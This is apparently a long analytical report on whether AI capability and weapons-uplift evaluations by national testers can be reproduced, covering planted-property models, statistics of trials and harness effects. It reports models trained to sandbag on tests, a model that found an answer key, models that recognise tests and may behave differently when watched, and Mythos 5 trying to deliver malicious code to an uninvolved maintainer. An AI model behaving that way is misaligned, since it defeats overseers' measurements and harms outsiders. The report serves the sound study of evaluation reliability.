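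People can play such a game only once with each model, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent as the investigator, so they could repeat the search hundreds of times. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right. The test included no blanks, meaning models without a planted habit, so wrong guesses carried no penalty.

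With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, without looking inside the tested model. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models and hurt with others. One of these was meant to make the models more honest, but it cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because models reported faults they did not have and the agent investigated them.

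Deeper access does not reliably produce better results. In the UK AISI contest, the blue team had the full weights from the start, and a tool that read Cedar's internal activity correctly pointed to deception, but the team didn't trust the tool enough to act on its result. Permission to train the models did help, but only on the tasks the team had time for. A government reading a tester's grade would need to know what access the tester had and for how long.

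### Would the grade carry over?

The way an examiner plants a property can matter as much as the tools a tester uses to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to train the habits into their models and two to teach the models not to confess. Averaged across the tools, the agent's success rate was 51.3% with the easiest combination of methods and 22.2% with the hardest.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of training method on how easily a planted property can be found. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted property.) They planted three harmless quirks, including false beliefs about baking cakes, and adjusted the training so that different versions showed each quirk about equally often. One of the tools they tried, which describes a model's internal activity in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time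 in models that had learned it directly, but 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up by imitating another model's answers. Quirks were also often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the developer's normal training, which is probably closer to how real habits arise.

On that evidence, a tester's grade on planted properties would overstate its ability to find natural ones. But planting can also make a property harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many planted models published by other researchers had lost some of their general ability or no longer reasoned naturally. Some could answer only "yes" or "no", which left an investigator with no explanation to read. One common tool for reading internal activity worked better on models that had stayed closer to their originals. An examiner therefore can't correct for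 planting by lowering every grade by a fixed amount.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a model with a planted property shows that property reliably, has kept its general ability and still produces natural output. An examiner could run these checks before sending a model out. Szablewski and colleagues advise testing each method on models made in many different ways.

Neither remedy deals with the main difference between locked models and commercial ones. A locked model underperforms because someone trained it to. When Japan's institute first tested GLM-5.3, the problem was a faulty harness, and testers probably face that kind of problem far more often. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password lock may be easier to overcome than deliberate underperformance that a future model begins without being trained to. A tester's failure to unlock a model is therefore more informative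 than a success. Other governments would have good reason to doubt a "no uplift" finding from a tester who can't open even a simple lock.

### Blanks and graded series

A model that lacks an ability is harder to make than one that hides it. Taylor and colleagues did not allow a blank to score more than five points below the model it came from, because nobody has a reliable way to show that a model has lost an ability for good. A lower score could mean that the red team had accidentally hidden the ability instead of removing it.

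One solution is to train a model from scratch without the relevant text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They wrote software to remove documents about topics with possible weapons uses, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, some on the filtered text and one on all the text. The strongest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on tests of these topics but equally well on unrelated tests.

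O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were also stable, which is valuable in a blank. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, so a tester could try hard to draw out a capability without turning the blank into a spiked sample. Taylor and colleagues' blanks were less stable, since training on one worked example was enough to blur the difference between them and the locked models.

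The filtered models could still use dangerous information if given it, for example through a search tool. A filtered model is therefore a blank only for tests without outside sources, and the examiner would have to specify which tools are allowed. It is also a poor substitute for a commercial model. O'Brien and colleagues stopped improving the unfiltered model once it got 50% on a four-choice biology test, where guessing gives 25%. They did not train any of the models to hold a conversation, so researchers could not use them in a human uplift trial.

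Another technique could produce a spiked sample and its blank together. The developer trains a model so that knowledge of one subject is stored in a small, identifiable part of it, then makes a copy with that part deleted. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions this as a way to give trusted users the full version and everyone else the reduced one. A tester would receive both versions under code numbers and have to identify which one had the part deleted.

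That study's own experiment is closer to a graded series. It trained protein models of several sizes on data with different amounts of filtering, and measured how much computing it took to restore the missing ability. An examiner could ask testers to rank the models in such a series. Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, so a correct ranking is unlikely to be luck. A ranking test would have revealed the fault in Japan's run, which put two models in the wrong order. It would not detect a fault that lowered every score equally, which could still put a dangerous model's score below a government's threshold.

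The examiner also has to be sure how the models rank in their knowledge of a subject. Models trained on more text about it should know more, but the examiner would need to confirm this for each set of models, using tests at least as good as the participants'.

### Transcripts, harmless tasks and consensus

Fixed transcripts avoid most of these difficulties. Every tester grades the same text, so their results don't depend on prompts, luck or the company that hosts the model. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) shows how an examiner might prepare them. It compared four automatic graders of customer-service agents with people who read the same transcripts without knowing which model had produced them or what the automatic graders had concluded. While preparing the packets of reading material, the researchers found that a software fault had cut short some of the tool results, so they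 fixed it and remade every packet. Testers who received the faulty packets would have graded an incomplete record.

Experts' grades are a weak standard, however, when the experts disagree, as they did in the Network's exercise on fraud. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) describes a way to avoid relying on them. The study used 480 pairs made from 120 answers to dual-use biology questions, with a known difference between the two versions in each pair. Some changes affected only formatting, so a good grader's content marks should not move. Others corrupted an answer that a computer could check, so the accuracy mark should fall. A third group inserted instructions addressed to the grader, which the grader should ignore. None of the changes added a biological procedure, so the material became no more dangerous. The paper calls this an initial audit and bases no main claim on it, but the design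 would suit a proficiency test well.

Graded transcripts can't measure whether a tester can get a dangerous answer out of a model. A tester with excellent graders and poor prompts would pass the test, then report no uplift from models that provide a lot of it.

Harmless tasks could test more of the process. An examiner might ask several testers to measure how much an AI model helps novices with a safe laboratory procedure. A much larger trial beforehand would supply the assigned value. No other design tests how well a tester recruits people, assigns them to groups and judges their work. But a harmless task doesn't trigger a model's safeguards, and a model skilled at safe biology may not know dangerous biology. In O'Brien and colleagues' models, for example, filtering greatly reduced dangerous knowledge but left general ability intact.

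The testers' consensus would be the least useful assigned value here. In the UK AISI contest, the blue team relied mainly on prompts at first and trusted Cedar. Several teams using the same approach might well have reached the same conclusion.

### Giving everyone the same model

Every laboratory in an OPCW proficiency test receives a portion of the same soil. For an open-weight model or one that the examiner has made, the equivalent is a set of files, and testers can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that their copies are identical. Identical files can still behave differently. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A host may round the model's numbers to save memory, or limit how much text it can process at once. A mistake in the template that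 formats a conversation can also make a model perform worse. Even with randomness set to zero, answers can vary because of how the host groups requests.

The examiner therefore has to fix the model version, the safeguards and how the model is served. If the test is meant to measure elicitation, the examiner should leave the prompts, tools and number of attempts to the testers.

Commercial models on a company's own servers are much harder to keep unchanged during a test. If the company tightens a safeguard on Wednesday, a tester who finished on Tuesday may report that the model explains a dangerous step, and one who starts on Thursday may report that it refuses. Both would be right, but an examiner who didn't know about the change would think one of them had made a mistake. The OPCW's sixth test had a similar problem, but chemists could still find what was left of the missing chemical. An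 outsider can't inspect a hosted model's weights to see if they have changed.

The company could promise to freeze one version of the model during the test. The examiner could also ask the model a fixed set of questions before and after each tester's turn. These questions would reveal only large changes. If the model gets about 70% of 400 questions right, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the examiner could not confidently detect a change of less than about 6.5 points in the total score. Some questions would also have to test the safeguards, since a change to them might not affect the other answers.

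If the examiner instead hosted the model and let all the testers connect to it, the examiner could read their questions, which a nuclear weapons laboratory is unlikely to accept. This is a strong argument for reference models that the examiner owns and can send out as files.

### Leaks

A known-answer test works only while the testers don't know the answer. Taylor and colleagues have published their models and explained what is wrong with each, and Sheshadri and colleagues have also released theirs. These models are now good for practice, much like the OPCW's easier exercise for newcomers, but an examiner can't grade testers with them and would need new models for every round.

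Testers could also work out the answer by comparing a planted model with the public model it came from. Taylor and colleagues barred the blue team from trying to identify the originals. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally worked better with an original for comparison, and many commercial models have none. An examiner could enforce the ban by starting from a model that nobody else has, though that would cost more.

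Test material can also leak to the models. If a later model is trained on the test questions, it will score higher without being more capable. An agent with internet access may look up the answers during the test, or find a solution file left in its workspace. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) mentions a model that located the answer key. The Network recommends keeping questions private, cutting off the internet where the task doesn't need it, and searching transcripts for signs of cheating. An examiner could test this by leaving a fake answer key in the workspace and seeing which testers notice that the model used it.

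### Models that recognise a test

Even with perfect secrecy, a model may detect that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked AI models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The four open models it tried scored between 0.78 and 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leading commercial models also scored well above chance.

Models can recognise a test without being asked about it. *The Evaluation Differential* cites measurements of a model's internal activity that showed signs of recognition on about 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Testers who look only for suspicions that the model writes down will miss many cases. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls counts of written suspicions a lower bound.

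UK AISI's report of October 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, shows how this can spoil a comparison. In July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer uninvolved in the exercise during one of the institute's hacking tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how often they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and its Opus 5.5 never did.

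That looks like a great improvement, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. Mythos 5 had considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behave better or just recognise tests better. In 89% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. The institute left Astra out of the recreation of the July incident because it could not be confident what the results meant.

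These experiments measured how models behave, and it is less clear whether recognising a test also changes how well they do on tests of ability. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises evidence on both sides. In some studies, raising or lowering a model's awareness of tests changed its behaviour on safety questions, in different directions for different models. In another, adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most a small effect on open-weight models' answers.

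If models score lower when they recognize a test, a round robin could penalize the best tester. For example, if nine testers use obviously artificial tasks and a tenth uses lifelike ones, the model might hold back for the nine and perform fully for the tenth, whose result would then look like an outlier. An examiner with a suitable reference model would know that the tenth result was the accurate one. Oak was a crude example of such a model. It hid its ability on hacking puzzles when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation, and showed that ability when the indentation was two spaces.

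An examiner could also use the model in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to grade how realistic each tester's tasks are. The model was trained to leave a mark in its output when it recognises a test, even if it never says so. The examiner could send it to several testers and count the marks, with fewer marks suggesting more realistic tasks. The count would be only a rough guide to how other models would react, since they may notice different clues.

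## Can measurements of weapons uplift be repeated by another tester?

Weapons uplift depends on both the model and the people using it, and an examiner can send every tester the same model but not the same people. Testers base their findings on question sets, expert red-teaming (the judgement of experts who try the model out), and controlled trials with people. Trials come closest to measuring uplift, but they are the hardest to repeat.

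### Question sets

A second tester who can get the questions and the model can rerun a question set fairly quickly, but small changes in software can still change the scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Claude Opus 5 outscored Claude Mythos 5 on the old version, 0.59 to 0.56, but scored lower on the new one, 0.55 to 0.59.

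Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, and that seems right for most purposes. Both models scored far above the human expert average of 0.221 under either version. A government would get the same answer each time about whether a model beats experts, but not about which of the two models is more dangerous.

Whether a model reaches a fixed pass mark can also depend on how wordy its answers are. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on either of two long virology tasks as notable. In June 2026, it reported that Mythos 5 had scored 0.77 on one of them, lower than two older models. Mythos 5 wrote shorter answers and often skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards. Anthropic did not believe the lower score meant that the model was less capable.

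Testers may also agree because they use questions from the same supplier. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that all the leading AI companies have cited tests from their organisation, SecureBio, in documents about their models or their handling of risk. SecureBio also has a research contract with CAISI and is involved in another contract to supply biology tests to the EU's AI Office. A flaw in one of its question sets could therefore mislead a company, CAISI and the AI Office in the same way.

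### Expert judgement

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to develop a dangerous plan with a model and then rate how much it helped. Anthropic's scale runs from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could provide). In its card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic treated a median rating of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model could help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

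Anyone can reuse the scale, but experts differ in what they know and how they question the model. In September 2026, two of the chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1 gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third expert gave it a 0.

Suppose that two-thirds of all suitable chemists would give this model a 3 and the rest would give it a 0. A panel of three, chosen at random, would have a median of 3 about 74% of the time and 0 about 26% of the time. Two such panels would therefore reach opposite conclusions about 38% of the time. With 15 chemists on each panel, this would fall to about 16%. But many countries probably don't have 15 people who know enough about chemical weapons and are free to do the work.

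A larger panel does not correct a bias that the experts share. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview noticed that it helped most in areas the user knew least about, but one warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people find it hard to spot errors outside their own field.

Anthropic has come close to repeating one expert exercise. It paired biologists with people skilled at using AI models, and gave each team 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. The biologists were either specialists in plant disease or general microbiologists. In June, with Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. In September, with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams did slightly better overall than the three generalist teams, although the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

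The change of model may have had little to do with this reversal. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the top two of the six places would still go to the same side by chance 40% of the time. Because every team had the model, the exercise could not show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

### Trials with people

A controlled trial answers that kind of question by including a group without the model. If *p₁* is the success rate with the model and *p₀* is the rate without it, testers can state the uplift in two simple ways:

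difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

Some studies use a third measure, the odds ratio, which compares the odds of success, p / (1 − p), in the two groups. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.5 and a difference of about 12 percentage points.

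The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates here only because success was rare. If success rose from 15% to 75%, the ratio of success rates would be 5 and the odds ratio 17. UK AISI's "almost five times more likely" could refer to either measure.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the company Scale AI and from SecureBio, tested people at computers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which Active Site ran. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues ran a small pilot with employees of Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, and described it in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Anthropic has also run trials before releasing its models.

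| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% succeeded with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology questions and computing tasks | Just over 17% accuracy with models, about 5% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | A common laboratory procedure | Too few people for a significant result |
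| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 18 PhD-level biologists | A written protocol for recovering a virus | Significantly better protocols with the model |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 10 PhD-level chemists | Plans involving a new chemical agent | Moderate uplift compared with the internet alone |

The first three trials used older models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's trials used newer models but had very few participants. Only six biologists worked without Mythos Preview, and three chemists without Mythos 5. For Mythos 5, Anthropic also asked five teams of three to plan a biological catastrophe. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had at least one critical gap.

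UK AISI has said more publicly about uplift than any other national tester. According to Transformer, UK AISI's internal studies found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have an AI model. This finding may be compatible with Active Site's apparently opposite result, because the models and tasks could have been quite different. To check whether the two results conflict, another government would need UK AISI's study design, its sample sizes and the success rate of novices without AI.

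### What changes the number

Active Site's data alone could support several conclusions. The main result was that four of the 77 people with AI models finished all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. But on one of those tasks, growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. If the models made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

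That calculation counted everyone who had started the trial. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the probability was 0.025. Both analyses are legitimate, and Hong and colleagues published both, but a tester would have found uplift by reporting only the second and none by reporting only the first. Hong and colleagues also used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. A two-sided test would have doubled the 0.025 to about 0.05, right at the limit.

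The researchers also checked how far people got before giving up or running out of time. A larger share of people with models than without them reached each of 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A government worried about a patient attacker might care more about these steps than about who finished within eight weeks.

Participants differ in how much they get out of the same model. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using AI models scored 0.253 on one set of molecular biology questions, while the models alone scored 0.492. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a photograph to them, although everyone had received four hours of training in using AI. A tester who trained people for a week might find more uplift, and could reasonably argue that a serious attacker would practise for that long too.

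Measured uplift depends on what the control group can use. On one of Zhang and colleagues' long tasks, people without AI models scored 0.582 and people with them scored 0.534. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the work that a model could have helped with. Both they and Active Site kept AI-written summaries out of the control group's search results. A tester who left the summaries on would be giving the control group some help from AI, and would probably find a smaller effect. Anthropic avoids part of this problem by defining uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, but testers can't give a control group the internet as it was in 2023.

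In Anthropic's virus protocol trials, graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures. Protocols by people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, while those by people using the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Time limits may explain this odd result. Everyone had 16 hours of working time, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread it over four days and the Opus 4.6 group over only three. Chance is an equally good explanation, since each group had only ten people.

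The choice of pass mark affects the result even when an instrument does the grading. Active Site cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little material to reach it. It did this after the trial ended but before it knew who had been in which group, so the change could hardly have favoured either group. A second tester who kept the original mark would still have held participants to a harder standard.

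### Two good testers with opposite verdicts

Even testers who make all the same choices will often disagree. Suppose a model truly raises success from 10% to 20%, and two equally good testers each run a trial with 75 people per group. The standard error of the difference they measure is:

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 75 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 75) ≈ 0.058

In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the result is significant only if the measured difference exceeds 1.96 × 0.058, or about 11.3 percentage points. Because the true difference is only 10 points, each tester has about a 41% chance of getting a significant result. The chance that one finds uplift and the other does not is 2 × 0.41 × 0.59, or about 48%.

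| People per group | Chance of a significant result | Chance that two testers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 41% | 48% |
| 150 | 69% | 43% |
| 300 | 93% | 12% |
| 600 | 99.8% | 0.3% |

If the two testers pooled their data, they would have 150 people per group and a single verdict with a 69% chance of being correct. If each ran a trial of that size instead, they would still disagree almost as often as before, because disagreement is most common when each tester has about an even chance of being correct. Disagreement becomes rare only when each trial has several hundred people per group, and nobody has yet attempted a laboratory trial that large.

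The testers could avoid most of this disagreement by comparing their estimates instead of their verdicts. Each estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. If the estimates were compared using the En number, two good testers would disagree only about 5% of the time.

However, this comparison would also miss many bad testers. If the second tester trained participants so poorly that they gained nothing from the model, and 10% succeeded in both groups, the En number would show a disagreement with the good tester only about 26% of the time. A trial of this size is therefore too noisy to serve as a proficiency test, even when a good tester has run the same trial for comparison.

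Active Site's experience shows that even a well-planned trial can end up too small. The researchers expected 18.8% of people to finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% to finish with it, so about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the effect. Far fewer people finished in both groups. Only 6.6% succeeded without AI, and at that rate the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12%. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers later combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that models multiply success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

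Large effects are much easier to confirm. If models raised success fivefold, from 6.6% to 33%, each of two testers with 75 people per group would have about a 99% chance of a significant result, and they would almost always agree. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. A government that acts only on fivefold effects could rely on trials like those already run, but one that wants to act on a doubling of success would need much larger trials.

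### Running a trial again

A chemist who doubts a result can often analyse what is left of the sample, but a tester can't repeat an uplift trial on the same people, because after eight weeks in a laboratory they are no longer novices. A second trial needs new recruits, who may differ from the first group. Zhang and colleagues had ten of their participants alternate between tasks with AI and tasks without it, which gave more data per person, but those participants could carry over what they learned from one task to the next.

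The model is unlikely to stay the same either. Four leading models came out during Active Site's trial, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and whose staff helped run the trial. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days. The trial therefore measured a changing mixture of models, which a second tester would struggle to reproduce even with unlimited money.

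The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR thinks money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can organise such work. It estimates that LAB-Bench, the set of biology questions the American institute used in 2024, cost even more to create. But a tester can run the questions on each new model for very little, while a trial needs new people every time.

METR therefore proposes trials about every six months, each covering several models, with quicker tests in between. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. Two national testers could also each run half of one trial at the same time, using the same models, tasks and graders. This would double the sample but make the testers less independent of each other.

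METR's plan assumes that a company can strengthen a model's safeguards later if a trial turns out badly. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so governments would need the evidence before release, when there is least time to collect it.

### Grading the parts

If whole trials are too slow and noisy to grade, an examiner could grade the separate skills that go into them. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), which covers both uplift studies and question sets, divides the work into design, implementation, execution and documentation. An examiner could organize the test around these stages, but would have to turn RAND's suggestions into tasks with pass marks.

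Trial design is fairly easy to examine on paper. The examiner gives every tester the same brief and asks for a plan, including how many people to recruit, which has a right answer. A two-sided trial needs about 263 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, so a plan for 75 would lose marks. The examiner could also give marks for fixing the main outcome in advance and for keeping graders from knowing which participants had the model.

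Active Site would have done well on a design exam. Its researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, had an independent statistician assign people to groups and hid the assignments from almost all staff. They still recruited too few people because they had guessed the success rates wrong. Experts and skilled forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. A design exam can show that a tester plans sensibly, but not that it will guess such unknowns correctly.

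The tester's statistical analysis may be the best part to grade. An examiner can simulate trial data from known success rates, add some dropouts and a few control participants who secretly used AI, and ask each tester for the uplift and a 95% margin. A computer can produce a hundred such datasets at almost no cost, enough to remove most of the luck from the grade. A tester's margins should contain the true uplift in about 95 of the 100 datasets. If they contained it in only 80, the tester would be understating its uncertainty. The exam would also show whether testers confuse ratios of success rates with odds ratios.

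As with transcripts, an examiner can test scoring with fixed material. The examiner plants critical errors in protocols for a harmless procedure and counts how many each tester catches. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use the same criteria and graders when comparing models, and that advice would be more useful if the graders had passed such a test. Good marks on harmless protocols would not prove that a tester's experts can judge dangerous ones, because the relevant knowledge is scarcer.

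How a trial was carried out is much harder to examine from a distance. A tester has to recruit suitable people, keep them coming and stop the control group from using AI. In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and four people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI tools. An inspector could visit the site and check the attendance records, which websites were blocked and who had access to the group assignments. Accreditation bodies make similar checks when they inspect ordinary laboratories.

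Good documentation would let another team recalculate the result from the tester's data, and an examiner could ask a team to do this. Active Site has published its analysis code, which makes this easier. Paskov and colleagues also mention shared libraries of standard tasks and software that records which version a tester used. Both would help a second tester set up a similar trial, even if the original models were no longer available.

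A tester could pass all these exams and still produce a wrong finding. If it gets each of five stages right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all five right only about 77% of the time. The exams would also largely miss how well the tester prepares participants to use the model, which seems to affect the result a lot.

The final step, judging whether a measured uplift crosses a threshold, has a right answer only if the threshold is precise. In its Mythos Preview card, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, which was the ability to "significantly help" well-supported teams. But it admitted that on a very literal reading, this model and many others already crossed it. By September it had reworded the threshold as the ability to stand in for scarce human experts. Under the earlier wording, an examiner could not have justified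 failing a tester for either finding.

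## What would a disagreement between testers reveal?

Suppose British testers find that a model gives weapons uplift and Japanese testers find that it doesn't. One team may have done poor work, or the teams may have tested different versions of the model, applied different thresholds to similar scores, or gotten different results by chance. A third government that wants to act on one of the findings needs to know which happened, and each leaves a sign that investigators can look for.

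| Source of the disagreement | Sign that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Chance | The gap shrinks when both testers add more runs |
| Software error | The logs show attempts that broke off or received no score, and a repair closes the gap |
| Model version or safeguards | The testers' copies differ, or only one tester's transcripts contain many refusals |
| Elicitation effort | The lower score rises when that tester uses the other's prompts, tools and computing budget |
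| Choice of tasks | The testers agree on the tasks they share but not overall |
| Grading | The testers give different marks to the same transcripts |
| Secret knowledge | The testers differ only on tasks where a classified fact decides the mark |
| Thresholds | The scores agree but the findings differ |
| Bias in a state's favour | The gap depends on which country made the model, and closes when the tester doesn't know |

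Testers who disagree should compare their records first, because this takes little work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what can differ between two tests, including the model's exact version, settings, tools and computing budget, the prompts, the grader and the scoring formula. If the records match and the results still differ, the testers have to repeat some of the testing.

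### Separating luck from the tester

Laboratories separate luck from real differences by having each participant repeat its measurement. They then split the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation:

total variance = variance between testers + variance between repeated runs by one tester

Suppose four testers each run the same test five times on the same model, and their averages are 62, 64, 63 and 47. Each tester's own runs have a standard deviation of 3, so the run-to-run variance is 9. The four averages have a variance of about 64.7. A little of that is luck, because an average of five runs still has a variance of 9/5, or 1.8. The rest is the variance between testers:

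64.7 − 1.8 ≈ 62.9

The standard deviation between testers is therefore about 7.9. The total variance for a single run by a random tester is 62.9 + 9, or 71.9, and differences between testers account for about 87% of it. Nearly all of the variance between testers comes from the fourth tester. The other three testers' averages have a variance of only 1, less than chance alone would usually produce, so there is no sign that those three differ.

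More runs would not bring the fourth team closer to the others. To find the cause, it can run the first team's protocol, using the same prompts, tools, limits and grading rules. Suppose it then scores 61, one point below the first team's average. Luck could easily explain a gap that small. The fourth team must have a sound copy of the model and staff who can follow instructions, so the fault is in its own protocol. If it scored 47 again instead, the investigators would suspect its copy of the model or the computers running it.

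The first team should also try the fourth team's protocol. If it scores 62 again, the written protocol does not explain the gap, and the fourth team probably did not follow it. Once a swap has narrowed down the cause, the teams can change one setting at a time until the gap closes, much as the Singaporean and American institutes did when they debugged their scores in 2024.

When there are many testers and AI models, statisticians use a mixed model, which can estimate the variation from testers, questions and repeated runs together. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST recommends mixed models in its guidance on statistics for AI tests because they can measure uncertainty more precisely, provided that the evaluator specifies them correctly. NIST also distinguishes an AI model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Testers who used different question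 sets can compare only their estimates of the broader accuracy, which usually have wider margins of error.

None of these methods can detect a fault that all the testers share, and testers increasingly share software. CAISI's agent tests, for example, use an agent built into Inspect, a program from UK AISI. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe their work on a public collection of more than 70 tests for Inspect and warn that errors in such a collection could spread to everyone who uses it. To catch errors, they compare each new test's results with published ones and investigate any deviation of more than 5%. Such deviations are fairly common, because published results often leave out settings such as the randomness of the model's output.

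Even one tester can publish two figures for the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026) gave the model a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, with a standard error of 0.9. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI's joint report on Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% without explaining the change. If both figures have the same standard error, their En number is about 1.0, right at the limit. The difference might be due to chance or to a change in the set-up. Japan's corrected average for GLM-5.2, 3.37 out of 16, is 21.1%, very close to CAISI's first figure.

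Luck can matter even more when the question is whether a model can do something at all. In the joint tests, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a second tester making ten attempts would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no success. Two equally good testers making ten attempts each would give opposite answers about 45% of the time. The tester who saw a success would be right, because a single genuine success shows that the model can do the task.

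### One model at 70% and at 100%

The software around a model, called a harness, can produce much larger gaps. The clearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. The games are unrelated to weapons, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind them, has published results for the same models with two different harnesses.

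The second harness followed a complaint. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff investigated a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol. They read the game records and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves instead, the score nearly tripled and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

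OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score. But ARC Prize has since run an adapted harness with the same two features and found an even wider gap for a newer model (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It did so with the adapted harness and scored 70.3% with the standard one, an ARC Prize figure that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

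| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, run by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra (non-public games) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness can also hide or exaggerate the effect of other choices. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The model's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapted one. Two testers who picked different levels could therefore differ by as much as 45 points with the standard harness, but by at most about three with the adapted one.

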